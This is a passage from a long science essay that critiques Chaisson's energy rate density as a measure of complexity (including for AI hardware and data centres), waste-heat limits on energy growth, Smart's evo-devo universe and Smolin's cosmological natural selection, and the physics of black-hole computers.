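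Racks are also drawing more power. 3DTested reports that NVIDIA plans racks of up to 600 kilowatts for 2027. At 600 kilowatts, a rack would have a higher energy rate density than a Blackwell rack unless it weighed more than about 6.8 tonnes. It would still need to reach 14 million erg/s/g to match a burning candle.

### Efficiency counts against a computer

Computers have the same problem as Solis's refrigerators. If an engineer redesigns a chip to do the same calculations at the same speed with half the power, and its mass stays the same, its energy rate density halves. Switching Rubin from its 2,300-watt setting to its 1,800-watt setting also lowers its energy rate density by 22%, even though the hardware is unchanged.

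Koomey (2011) found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s. At that rate, it increases by a factor of about 200 billion over 60 years. In later measurements, the doubling time after 2000 was longer, at about 2.6 years. Chaisson's scores rose only about fourfold between ENIAC and the laptop, so they leave out almost all of this improvement.

AI processors are still improving. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server seller 2CRSi, reports that a Rubin processor can do 50 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 15 quadrillion for its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra. Power rose from about 1,400 watts to 2,300, so calculations per watt roughly doubled. NVIDIA promises ten times the performance per watt for its whole new system (Shein, 2026, *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*),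 but that figure is the company's own claim, not an independent measurement.

This comparison also supports Chaisson in one respect. The newer processor has 336 billion transistors, about 1.6 times the older one's 208 billion, and power increased by almost the same factor. Since both processors have two main pieces of silicon of about the same size, energy rate density rose in step with the number of parts. It would stop doing so if engineers cut the power used by each transistor faster than they added transistors.

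The brain is the most awkward case for energy rate density. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* calls it a paradox that one of the most complex objects known needs only about 20 watts. A single Rubin processor uses 115 times as much power.

### Two AI models on the same rack

The AI models that run on these racks are huge collections of numbers, called weights. The computer multiplies and adds these numbers to turn a question into an answer, and training adjusts them until the answers improve.

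Energy rate density can't reliably distinguish a capable AI model from one that produces gibberish. If an engineer replaced all of a capable model's weights with random numbers, the rack running it would still do the same number of multiplications for each word of output. The rack's power might change a little, because chips use slightly different amounts of energy to handle different numbers, but its mass would stay the same.

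If the processors are equally busy throughout training, they use about as much power on the first day, when the model can do nothing useful, as on the last. One finished model can use more power than another because it is larger or keeps the processors busier, but this doesn't show that it is more capable. Engineers also test a chip's cooling by running programs that do pointless arithmetic, and these can raise its energy rate density more than useful work does.

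Chaisson could reply that he never claimed to measure intelligence. That is consistent, but then his curve can't show how capable AI is now or when it might overtake people. He would also have to say that training a model adds almost nothing to the complexity of the system running it. A similar problem arises with the brain, since its blood flow is at most about 10% lower when idle than when working on a task.

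Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, offers two practical ways to measure complexity: the information needed to describe a system, or the rate of energy flow per unit mass (energy rate density). When a computer is switched off, its energy rate density drops to zero, but describing its circuits takes as much information as before.

Functional information would in principle be a better way to compare the trained and random models. Only a tiny fraction of possible sets of weights would let a model hold a conversation or write a working program, so a trained model would score much higher. Nobody knows how to calculate that fraction for a large model.

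### Waste heat

Growing energy use carries one physical risk, waste heat, that follows from well-established laws. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy that does useful work. A data centre turns almost all the electricity it takes in into heat, whatever it computes. The risk depends on total power rather than power per gram. If the population doubled and energy use per person stayed the same, society's energy rate density would not change, but its waste heat would double.

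The world uses about 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and other human influences on the climate add nearly 3 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a minor contributor to warming for now.

Steady growth would change that. At 2% a year, energy use would be 100 times as large in about 230 years; at 1%, it would take about 460 years. Waste heat would then be about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by roughly 3°C.

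Chaisson raised the problem in a 2008 paper in *Eos*, and he goes through the calculation in *Future Evolution*. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, so raising it by 3 degrees requires (291/288)⁴, or about 1.04 times as much heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so people would have to add about 4,800 terawatts. Starting from 19 terawatts, that takes eight doublings, or about 280 years at 2% growth.

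He also tries a scenario in which the population levels off at 9 billion, rich countries increase their energy use by 1% a year and poorer countries by 5% until they catch up. In that case 3°C of warming takes about 320 years. He acknowledges that climate feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, could reduce the energy needed for this warming. He says this makes his dates the earliest likely ones, but society would reach a smaller total sooner, so they should be the latest likely ones.

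These estimates apply to energy from fossil fuels, nuclear reactors and underground heat. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not people use it first, so Chaisson recommends solar, wind and wave power, which all draw on the Sun's energy. Solar panels add some heat if they cover bright ground that reflected sunlight, but much less than burning fuel to generate the same electricity. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down would also add heat, because it would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

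Chaisson's view that solar energy could support economic growth "perhaps indefinitely" is too optimistic if growth means using more energy every year. If energy use grew by 1% a year, then in less than 900 years society would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, leaving none for forests or crops. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculated that growth of around 1% a year could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from a star or from the planet itself.

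AI contributes very little to this total so far. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. The data centres' average power use was 47 gigawatts, or about a quarter of 1% of the world's energy use. This produces less than a ten-thousandth of a watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Generating the electricity from fuel roughly doubles or triples the heat, because power stations give off heat as well.

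The agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of nearly 15% a year. If that rate continued, data centres alone would produce 4 watts of heat per square metre by about 2100. They would then need 100 times as much energy as the world uses today, so other limits would almost certainly stop this growth first.

Forecasters have overestimated the energy use of computers before. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001) describes reports that computers and the Internet already used 8% or 13% of American electricity and would use half of it by 2010. In 2010, data centres used about 2%, and the total would still have been far below half with home and office computers included.

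## The argument that the universe develops as an organism does

Chaisson expects more complexity but no particular outcome, so in his scheme nobody could have foreseen computers. Smart thinks somebody could have foreseen them, at least in outline. He bases this on a comparison of the universe with living things, in which some changes are random and others happen the same way every time.

An acorn can only grow into an oak, but nobody can predict where each twig will be. Smart calls the growth of the oak development, meaning change that reaches the same result through the same stages each time. The position of the twigs is an example of what he calls evolution, which is branching, experimental and unpredictable change.

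Biologists use "evolution" to cover both variation and natural selection, and "development" to mean an organism's growth from a fertilised egg. Smart uses "evolution" for variation alone and treats natural selection as a joint product of evolution and development. He sets out the argument in a chapter of *Cosmos and Culture* (Dick and Lupisella, 2009), a volume in NASA's history series. There he writes "evo devo" without a hyphen to distinguish his speculation from evo-devo biology, an established science of how the growth of embryos and the evolution of species affect each other.

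His argument has five steps:

1. Every organism shows both unpredictable variety and predictable development.
2. A small set of genes, which change very little over millions of years, guides development. The other genes vary more freely.
3. Identical twins have the same genes. They differ in details such as fingerprints and the wiring of the brain, but they agree in body plan and mature at similar rates.
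4. The constants of physics, such as the strength of gravity and the masses of particles, are the universe's genes.
5. Two universes with the same constants would therefore contain different stars and species but pass the same milestones, including life, technology and machine intelligence.

The comparison between universes and twins appears in *Evolution, Development and Complexity*, a 2019 volume that Georgiev, Smart and colleagues edited. In the earlier chapter, Smart lists five layers that he expects to appear in order in any universe like ours: physics, chemistry, biology, society and technology, which includes "postbiological" life.

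Biologists can check the first three steps, and the third needs some qualification. Smart counts lifespan among the things that identical twins share, but a study of 2,872 pairs of Danish twins found that genes accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in lifespan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution and Development* also describes how different environments can produce different normal forms from the same genes. A honeybee larva, for example, becomes a queen or a worker depending on what the other bees feed it. Two universes with the same constants but different starting conditions might likewise turn out quite differently.

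### The 95/5 rule

According to Smart's "95/5 rule", about 95% of the creation and control in a complex adaptive system is evolutionary and about 5% is developmental. He argues that so few people have noticed the universe developing because the random 95% obscures the predictable 5%.

His chapter gives two examples from biology. The first is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that lives as single cells but gathers into a many-celled body when food runs out. He says that perhaps 2–3% of its 13,000 genes belong to its developmental toolkit. The second is the growth of organs, where he says biologists can't predict the destinations of "perhaps 95 percent or more" of the cells. He also gives rough figures for ecology, the wiring of nerves and the spread of technology.

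One of these percentages is a share of genes and the other a share of cells. Neither is a share of "control", for which Smart gives no unit. The gene count also depends on the definition. In 2002 Van Driessche and colleagues reported that more than 25% of *Dictyostelium*'s genes change their activity when the cells gather. And a gene can stay nearly the same for a very long time without being involved in development. Yeast has no body to build, yet about a third of its genes have recognisable counterparts in humans because both species need them for basic jobs such as copying DNA.

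Smart presents the rule as tentative. He introduces the 5% with "let us propose", says the reasons for the rule are unclear to him, and suggests that scientists may simply find evolutionary processes easier to notice. To test the rule, researchers would have to define a unit of control, choose the systems before counting, and see whether the shares cluster around 5%.

His second step doesn't depend on the number. *What is Evo-Devo?* describes how surprised biologists were to find that a common core of genetic pathways guides development in a wide range of animals.

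### Why the universe would need ancestors

Embryos develop reliably because selection has acted on their genes over many generations. Embryos whose genes seriously disrupted development died without offspring, which left genes that usually produce a working body. If the constants of physics have no such history, calling them genes gives no reason to expect them to produce any particular outcome.

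A process can be predictable without having been shaped by selection. In 2008 the blog Evolving Thoughts, discussing the first conference of Smart's research community, pointed out that the "evolution" of stars is regular and predictable. Gravity and nuclear physics explain this regularity, and would also explain why two universes with the same constants both made stars. Smart needs selection to explain the later milestones, because nobody can calculate from the constants that intelligence will appear. If intelligent life had helped earlier universes to reproduce, selection could have made its appearance dependable, as it has made the heartbeat dependable in animals.

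Evo Devo Universe, a research community that Smart founded with the philosopher Clément Vidal, argues that the simplest assumption is that the universe had ancestors. It reasons on its website that replicating things inside the universe became complex through selection, so the universe probably did too. But snowflakes and hurricanes are also ordered, and they inherit nothing from earlier ones, so the universe might resemble them more than it resembles an animal.

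### Smolin's cosmological natural selection

Smart gets the missing ancestors from the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed in 1992 that universes reproduce. Smolin wanted to explain why the physical constants seem so well suited to stars and complex chemistry. Smithsonian magazine's *Earth’s Organisms Developed Via Evolution. Some Theorists Wonder* (2026) traces the idea to the physicists Bryce DeWitt and John Wheeler, who suggested that the matter crushed inside a black hole might expand again as a new universe with different physics. Smolin added that the new universe's constants differ only slightly from its parent's.

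If one universe makes ten black holes and another makes 1,000, and their descendants do the same, the first will have 1,000 great-grandchildren and the second a billion. A universe picked at random from that generation almost certainly belongs to the second line, even though neither line has died out or competed with the other for space. After enough generations, most universes should have constants close to a peak in black hole production, where almost any small change would mean fewer black holes.

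Physicists can test this by working out what would happen if a constant were slightly different. According to Smart's chapter in Dick and Lupisella, Smolin's team had done so for 8 of about 20 constants by the mid-1990s, using simple models. In those models, our universe seemed well suited to making black holes.

Life is only a by-product in Smolin's theory. Most black holes form from massive stars, and carbon and oxygen help cool the gas clouds where those stars form. Living things happen to use the same elements. In 2013 the biologist Andy Gardner and the physicist Joseph Conlon expressed the theory in the standard mathematics of evolutionary biology and concluded that universes would appear designed to make black holes.

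Smart therefore has to add that intelligence helps universes to reproduce, as the cosmologist Edward Harrison proposed in 1995. If civilisations did this by making extra black holes, they would have to make a great many. Stars have left about 40 billion billion black holes in the observable universe, according to a 2022 estimate. Raising that total by 1% would take 400 billion civilisations making a million each. Smart also suggests that intelligent beings might slightly improve the constants that the next universe inherits, but no known physics would let them do it.

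### A forecast about neutron stars

Smolin's best-known forecast is about neutron stars, which pack more than the mass of the Sun into a ball some 20 to 25 kilometres across. When the core of a massive star collapses, it becomes a neutron star or, if it is heavy enough, a black hole. The lower the mass limit for neutron stars, the more black holes a universe makes.

The physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown had argued that particles called kaons could form in the core of a neutron star and take the place of electrons. This would make the core softer, so it would collapse under less weight. Whether kaons form depends on their mass, which depends on the mass of the strange quark, one of the basic particles of matter. Smolin reasoned that the strange quark could be lighter or heavier without much effect on stars or chemistry. Selection should therefore have made it light enough for kaons to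 form, which would produce more black holes. If so, no neutron star should have more than about 1.6 times the Sun's mass.

Smolin later raised the limit to about 2 solar masses, citing better models of matter inside neutron stars. That was a fair reason, since his forecast had always depended on those models, but the change also made the forecast consistent with a neutron star of nearly 2 solar masses that astronomers reported in 2010.

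Astronomers can measure the masses of some pulsars, which are neutron stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. When a pulsar orbits another star, that star's gravity slightly delays the pulses that pass close to it. Astronomers calculate the star's mass from the delay, and then the pulsar's mass from the orbit. In 2021 they used this method to measure the pulsar PSR J0740+6620 at 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses. The original forecast was wrong, because this mass exceeds its limit of 1.6 by nearly seven times the uncertainty.

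The revised forecast is harder to judge, because 2.08 exceeds 2 by only slightly more than the measurement's uncertainty. In 2022 another team put PSR J0952−0607 at 2.35 solar masses, with an uncertainty of 0.17. That exceeds the limit by about twice the uncertainty, but the result relies on a model of how the pulsar heats its companion. Together, the two measurements make a limit of 2 look unlikely but don't quite rule it out.

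Smolin made a forecast that could be proved wrong, which most theories of other universes do not allow. A clear failure would count against the claim that selection has pushed the constants close to a peak, but it would not prove that our universe has no parent.

### Vilenkin's objection

The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin argued in 2006 that our universe cannot be at such a peak, because it would make more black holes if it had a larger cosmological constant. This constant is the energy of empty space, which speeds up the universe's expansion.

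Vilenkin was considering the time long after the last stars have burned out. Quantum theory implies that black holes would occasionally appear in nearly empty space through random fluctuations. These fluctuations would be extremely rare, but space would expand forever, so they would eventually produce far more black holes than stars ever did. A larger cosmological constant would make these fluctuations more frequent.

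Smolin replied that the objection depends on extending current theories to immense times and distances, where they probably fail. His doubt is reasonable, but his own proposal also relies on untested physics, since nobody knows what happens at the centre of a black hole.

### The idea since the Webb telescope

Smithsonian magazine describes new interest in Smolin's idea, much of it due to Julian Gough, an Irish novelist and poet who taught himself cosmology. Gough published his predictions online on 8 July 2022, four days before the James Webb Space Telescope released its first data. He reasoned that the earliest universes must have reproduced in the simplest way, with gas collapsing directly into giant black holes. He expected our universe to repeat this stage early on, as a human fetus briefly has gill-like folds. He therefore predicted that giant black holes formed first and then set off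 the formation of stars and galaxies, beginning within roughly 100 million years of the Big Bang.

Observations with the Webb telescope showed that galaxies formed earlier and faster than expected from standard models. In one galaxy, seen as it was 470 million years after the Big Bang, the central black hole had nearly as much mass as all the stars around it.

Gough deserves credit for publishing before the data came in. However, other cosmologists had already proposed that gas could collapse directly into giant black holes, without assuming that universes have ancestors. The discoveries support their idea at least as much as his.

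The cosmologist Stephon Alexander, of Brown University, calls cosmic evolution "a beautiful idea" but says that standard cosmology might also explain the early black holes. He wrote a 2021 paper with Smolin and others about how a universe might learn its own laws, so he is not a detached observer. He still says that any account of how black holes pass on slightly altered laws will have to come from a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't yet have.

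The article also mentions a 2025 study by the computer scientist Lior Shamir, who looked at 263 spiral galaxies in Webb images. Of these, 158 appeared to turn clockwise and 105 anticlockwise. If the directions were random, a split this uneven would turn up only about once in a thousand such samples. Shamir suggests that our universe may be inside a spinning black hole, but adds that the Milky Way's rotation might explain the result.

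### Would life take the same course twice?

Some of Smart's milestones could be predictable even if the universe has no ancestors. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many examples of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Whales look so much like fish that the ancient Greeks took them for fish, as Losos (2017) recounts. Octopuses and vertebrates each evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. Smart argues from such cases that many of the same forms would appear on any planet like the Earth, including language, tool use and the 35 or so basic body plans of animals.

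Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, thought the opposite. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) summarise his view that replaying the "tape of life" would produce radically different results.

The examples of convergence are less independent than they look. Whales and fish inherited their backbones from the same ancestor, and octopuses share many of their developmental genes with both. Life on another planet would share none of this. Smart's list also includes basic body plans, complex cells and grammatical language, each of which arose only once, as far as anyone knows. The evidence for convergence is therefore good for streamlined bodies but poor for the steps that led to computers. Farming did start independently in several places, but all the farmers belonged to one species with one kind of brain.

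In his 2009 chapter, Smart suggested testing such claims with fast-breeding organisms and named an experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski. Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from the same cell. Each day a researcher moves 1% of every population into fresh food, where it grows back to full size. This 100-fold growth takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100) a day, or roughly 2,400 a year. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can later thaw them to rerun part of the experiment.

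The populations in all 12 flasks changed in many of the same ways. They came to grow faster and have larger cells, and within 2,000 generations they lost the ability to live on a sugar called ribose. They differed in their use of citrate, which was also in the liquid and which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. According to course notes from the Eaton Lab, no population used the citrate for the first 30,000 generations, and then a single population began to at around generation 31,500.

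Lenski's colleague Zachary Blount went back to the frozen samples to see whether the bacteria would evolve to use citrate again. They did so 17 times in about 3,200 replays. All 17 cases started from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later, though he also tested samples from generation 15,000 and earlier. This suggests that earlier mutations had made the change more likely, as Gould would have expected.

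In 2016, however, researchers at the University of Idaho got *E. coli* to evolve the ability to use citrate 46 times, in some cases within about a dozen generations, by growing the bacteria where citrate was the main food left. An outcome rare in one environment can be routine in another. Smart expects a mixture of predictable and unpredictable outcomes, and Lenski's experiment produced both. It can't show whether intelligence is more like the larger cells or the use of citrate.

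### Carter's improbable steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is very improbable, even though it evolved here. Intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, close to half the Sun's total lifetime of around 10 billion years. The first figure depends on biology and the second on nuclear fusion, so it is odd that they are so similar.

If intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, it should have appeared on Earth long ago. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets run out of time, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late. Only those few planets have observers, so the evidence available to observers is biased. This kind of bias is called a selection effect.

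If intelligence requires n improbable steps in a fixed order, each of which would take much longer on average than the available time T, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On planets where all the steps happen in time, they are on average evenly spaced, with T/(n + 1) left over at the end. Carter assumed that the Earth would last as long as the Sun and concluded that there were one or two such steps. Astronomers now think that the brightening Sun may make the Earth unfit for complex life in about a billion years. T would then be about 5.5 billion years, with one billion left over, so n + 1 would be about 5.5 and there would have been four or five steps.

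If there are five steps and each takes 100 billion years on average, the chance of completing them within 5.5 billion years is about 0.055⁵/120, or one in 240 million. The inhabitants of a planet that succeeded would see a series of milestones in their past, reached in order and fairly evenly spaced. Their history would look like the development of an embryo, even though about 95% of planets would not have completed the first step.

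Evo Devo Universe emphasizes how smoothly complexity has grown on Earth, even through mass extinctions. It compares this with pregnancy, in which the rate of loss falls from 40% in the first week to 0.1% in week 42 as the embryo becomes more stable. A reader of Smart's 2021 essay objected that the falling rate could reflect survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early and leave the healthy ones. Smart replied that mature organisms also have more ways to keep themselves stable, and that this was probably the larger effect, though he said he wasn't sure. Doctors can investigate the question by studying failed pregnancies, but nobody can do the same for planets because there are no records of any on which life failed.

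In his 2009 chapter, Smart argues that selection effects matter less if the universe favours the development of intelligent observers, and then writes, "Let us grant that bias exists and move on." But whether the universe does favour them is the point in dispute.

Carter's argument has its own weakness, because it assumes that the pace of evolution was independent of the planet's history. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), by Daniel Mills and colleagues, suggests that the steps may not have been improbable, and that each could happen only once the Earth's environment permitted it. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, and the air had too little for roughly the first four billion years. Humans would then have evolved about as soon as conditions allowed.

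Mills and colleagues also explain how an easy step could seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first lineage to take it may have filled the niche and kept out later ones.

If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence is less of a fluke, which supports Smart's argument. But the timetable would come from the chemistry of the Earth's air and oceans, and another planet might gain oxygen much later or never. Their proposal also needs testing, for instance by finding out how common oxygen is in the atmospheres of other planets. Neither they nor Carter tried to explain machine intelligence, so Smart's last milestone would lack support even if the proposal were correct.

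### Recognising development from a single case

Biologists recognise development because they have watched the same stages repeatedly. Someone who had observed only one frog and knew nothing of others would have seen a tadpole grow legs, and might have seen it lose one to a heron. Both events happened once, in a definite order, and the observer could not tell from them which one to expect in the next frog.

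Cosmologists have only one universe to study. The cosmologist Jenny Wagner compared drawing conclusions from it to "studying medicine on a single patient", according to Smithsonian magazine.

Smart's community replies that there are other ways to recognise development. Evo Devo Universe mentions computer simulations and surveys of ecosystems, which can reveal similar species on different continents. Its example of a simulation is the biologist Eric Davidson's model of the gene network that builds a sea urchin. But nobody could compare a simulated universe with another real one, the way biologists could compare Davidson's model with real sea urchins.

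A simulation could still provide indirect evidence if its physics were well tested and it showed that life and intelligence usually follow from the constants. Such a simulation is far beyond any current computer. Smart concedes in Dick and Lupisella that family trees of possible universes are "simply not possible in current simulation science", but he hopes that advances in biology, cosmology and computing will change this.

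Evidence from other planets is easier to imagine. If astronomers found life that had started independently of life on Earth, they would have a second case to compare, and further examples would help separate the usual stages from the accidents. This would support Smart's claim that some milestones are predictable, but it would not show that the universe has ancestors. Astronomers have observed enough stars to know that stars change in a regular sequence, for example, and they explain that sequence with physics alone.

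## The transcension hypothesis and the physics of very dense computers

An embryo develops towards an adult, so a universe that develops as an embryo does should also be heading somewhere. In *The transcension hypothesis*, which appeared in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in September 2012, Smart proposes that intelligent life is heading for black holes, or something much like them. He argues for this in five steps:

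1. The most complex systems have occupied ever smaller regions, from galaxies to planets, cities and computer chips.
2. They use ever less space, time, energy and matter for each unit of what they do. Smart calls this STEM compression, after the initials.
3. This path ends at the density of a black hole.
4. Black holes attract intelligence because they are ideal for computing, travelling forward in time, harvesting energy, merging with other civilisations, undergoing selection and making new universes.
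5. Almost no civilisation resists.

Smart concedes that all this may be impossible to prove with today's science. But engineers can check whether computers are still shrinking, and physicists can calculate a good deal about what a black hole could do for a civilisation.

### From galaxies to chips

Smart's sequence begins with matter spread through the whole universe, then moves to superclusters (huge groups of galaxies), galaxies, stars rich in heavy elements, the zones around stars where life is possible, bacteria, complex cells, human civilisations and industrial cities. He expects self-aware computers to come next, occupying a tiny part of a city. In *The transcension hypothesis* he roughly defines complexity as the number of unique combinations of structure and function in a system. Nobody has counted these for a galaxy or a city, so he has to choose the leading system at each stage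 by judgement.

The beginning of the list is probably in the wrong order. Most cosmologists think small galaxies formed first and gravity is still gathering them into clusters and superclusters. The later stages are in the right order, but they had to get smaller because anything that arises inside an older system starts out smaller than that system, as the first city did within the area occupied by humans. A fairer test would measure how far each new system spread afterwards. Photosynthetic bacteria spread through the sunlit ocean, people spread from Africa to every continent, and the Voyager 1 space probe is now about 25 billion kilometres away.

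Smart accepts that complex systems expand. His examples include exploding stars, sea creatures that colonised the land and people who colonised much of the Earth, and he expects intelligent robots to colonise the solar system soon. He sees these expansions as brief interruptions of the inward trend, because a system expands only until it reaches a limit or produces the next level of complexity.

However, Smart doesn't say how long a brief expansion can last or how far it can spread. Plants have covered the land for more than 400 million years. Probes could fill the galaxy in a quarter of that time and then stop at its edge. By Smart's rule this would be a limited expansion, yet his hypothesis is supposed to explain why nobody sees anything like it.

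Older systems also tend to stay where they are. Bacteria didn't disappear when animals evolved, and farms still feed cities. Even if the most complex part of a civilisation always moved inwards, the rest could remain visible.

### Less for each calculation, more in total

Computers provide the best evidence for STEM compression. The physicist Seth Lloyd writes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the area needed to store one bit fell from about a square centimetre to a square micrometre in the fifty years to 2000, a 100-million-fold reduction.

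Miniaturisation continues, but more slowly and unevenly. The chipmaker TSMC's densest fast memory cells took up 0.021 square micrometres in 2020, and the cells in the main version of its 2023 generation were no smaller. Chipmakers now get much of their improvement by adding silicon, for example by stacking memory chips or joining two large chips into one processor.

Energy use per operation still has a long way to fall. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules for each logical operation. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum for erasing a bit of information:

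E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly 30,000 times less than the transistor uses. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.6 years, computers will reach this limit in about 40 years. Operations that can run backwards, and so lose no information, can in principle use even less.

Reilly and Lloyd also treat the making or breaking of a chemical bond in a living cell as an operation, and estimate that one human body performs 10²⁰ to 10²² of them a second on about 100 watts. That is roughly as many operations as all the world's electronic computers perform. A strong bond involves about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, some 600 times less than the transistor uses. By this count, cells were more efficient than computers billions of years before computers existed, which is awkward for Smart. The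 comparison is loose, because a chemical bond isn't equivalent to a logical operation, but Smart needs some common unit of what systems do if his trend is to run from cells to chips.

STEM compression is also about the resources used per unit of work, whereas a civilisation's visibility depends on the total. If the energy per calculation halves while the number of calculations triples, total energy use rises by 50%. AI has followed this pattern so far, with data centres using more electricity every year even as processors do more calculations per watt. Efficiency makes calculations cheaper, which encourages people to do more of them.

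Smart's colleague Clément Vidal allows for both trends. *Black Holes* (Vidal 2011) combines the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, with the Barrow scale, which ranks them by how small an object they can manipulate. Vidal agrees with Smart that black holes attract intelligence. But in *The Beginning and the End* (2013) he says that greater energy use and greater efficiency are "definitely not incompatible", and that efficiency matters less when energy is plentiful. He suggests that some known X-ray-bright pairs of a star and a black hole may be civilisations at work. So a civilisation could follow Smart's inward path and still be conspicuous.

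### What a kilogram can compute

A mass M becomes a black hole when it is squeezed inside the radius

R = 2GM/c²

where G is the strength of gravity and c the speed of light. Black holes therefore have no single density. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has an average density of about 18 kilograms per cubic metre, a fiftieth of the density of water. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. If engineers packed a kilogram as tightly as an atomic nucleus, it would still be about two micrometres across, and they would have to shrink it by another 21 powers of ten to make a black hole. Lloyd says that no known technology could do this.

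He calculated what such a computer could do in *Nature* in 2000. Quantum theory limits how quickly anything with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, so the number of operations per second cannot exceed

2E/(πħ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A kilogram of matter contains mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of it went into computing, the limit would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

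The computer's size doesn't appear in this formula. Lloyd compares a kilogram spread over one litre with the same kilogram squeezed into a black hole:

| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | About 5 centimetres | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres |
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ bits |

Squeezing the computer makes it no faster overall, and it loses nearly all its memory, but its parts can communicate more quickly. In the litre version, a bit can change about ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine, so the parts have to work mostly on their own. In the black hole, a signal crosses in about the time a bit takes to change, which would help with calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

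The black hole also evaporates. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes emit radiation and lose mass, and that smaller ones do so faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most 10³² operations. He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus and performs 10⁴⁰ operations a second. It would match the black hole's lifetime total in ten nanoseconds and still exist afterwards.

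A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, and its computing speed grows in proportion to its mass, so doubling the mass allows 16 times as many operations in total. Lloyd's figures are not a practical design, because the litre version would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees, and even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a lower maximum speed for a one-kilogram black hole, about 10⁴⁷ operations a second, by taking account of gravity's effect on clocks.

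### Getting an answer out

A black hole computer is of little use to anyone outside it unless they can read the result, and in Einstein's theory of gravity, nothing that enters a black hole comes out. Lloyd suggests that a civilisation could get round this by encoding a problem in the matter it uses to make the hole, then looking for the answer in patterns in the Hawking radiation.

Nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a black hole. A black hole as massive as the Sun would have a temperature less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, and its radiation would be far too faint to see against the glow left over from the Big Bang. Most physicists expect the radiation to carry information out, but for theoretical reasons. Brakerski explains in *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* (2022) that losing the information would break the rule in quantum theory that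 a complete later state always determines the earlier one.

If physicists are right, the early radiation looks almost perfectly random, and useful information starts to emerge only when the hole has roughly half evaporated. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, that would take more than 10⁶⁶ years. According to *Universality of Black Hole Quantum Computing* (2016), coupling a device directly to the hole to read out the answer takes about as long as waiting for the radiation.

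An old black hole could release information much more quickly. Patrick Hayden and John Preskill imagined someone trying to destroy a diary by throwing it into a hole that was already more than half evaporated. A spy who had collected all the earlier radiation would need only a little more to recover the diary's contents. Yoshida and Kitaev describe such a hole as a mirror for information in *Efficient decoding for the Hayden-Preskill protocol* (2017).

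The spy would still have to decode the radiation. Daniel Harlow and Hayden argued in 2013 that this would probably take longer than the hole's remaining life, and later researchers linked the difficulty of decoding to the difficulty of breaking codes, according to *Black Hole Radiation Decoding in the Haar Random Oracle Model* (2026). The *Snowmass White Paper* (2022), part of a planning exercise by American particle physicists, describes the task as exponentially complex. If the number of steps doubled with each bit in Lloyd's one-kilogram hole, that number would have more than 10 quadrillion digits.

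These results rest on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard, and they may not apply to a carefully prepared black hole. *The Python's Lunch* (2019) notes that decoding becomes simple if someone can first put the hole and its radiation into a simple state. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could do that. Without a way to do it, a black hole might perform an enormous calculation whose result nobody could use.

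A civilisation that moved inside a black hole would not need to send its results out, but it would have little time to use them. In Einstein's theory, anything inside a non-rotating black hole reaches the centre in at most 15 microseconds if the hole has the Sun's mass, and in at most about four hours if it is a billion times as massive. Physicists do not know what happens at the centre.

### The best memory is slow to read

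Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, argue that no object can store more quantum information than a black hole of the same size. Adding information to any other device, they say, eventually requires so much energy in so small a space that the device collapses into a black hole. They therefore expect every sufficiently long-lived civilisation to end up using black holes, without assuming that the universe develops.

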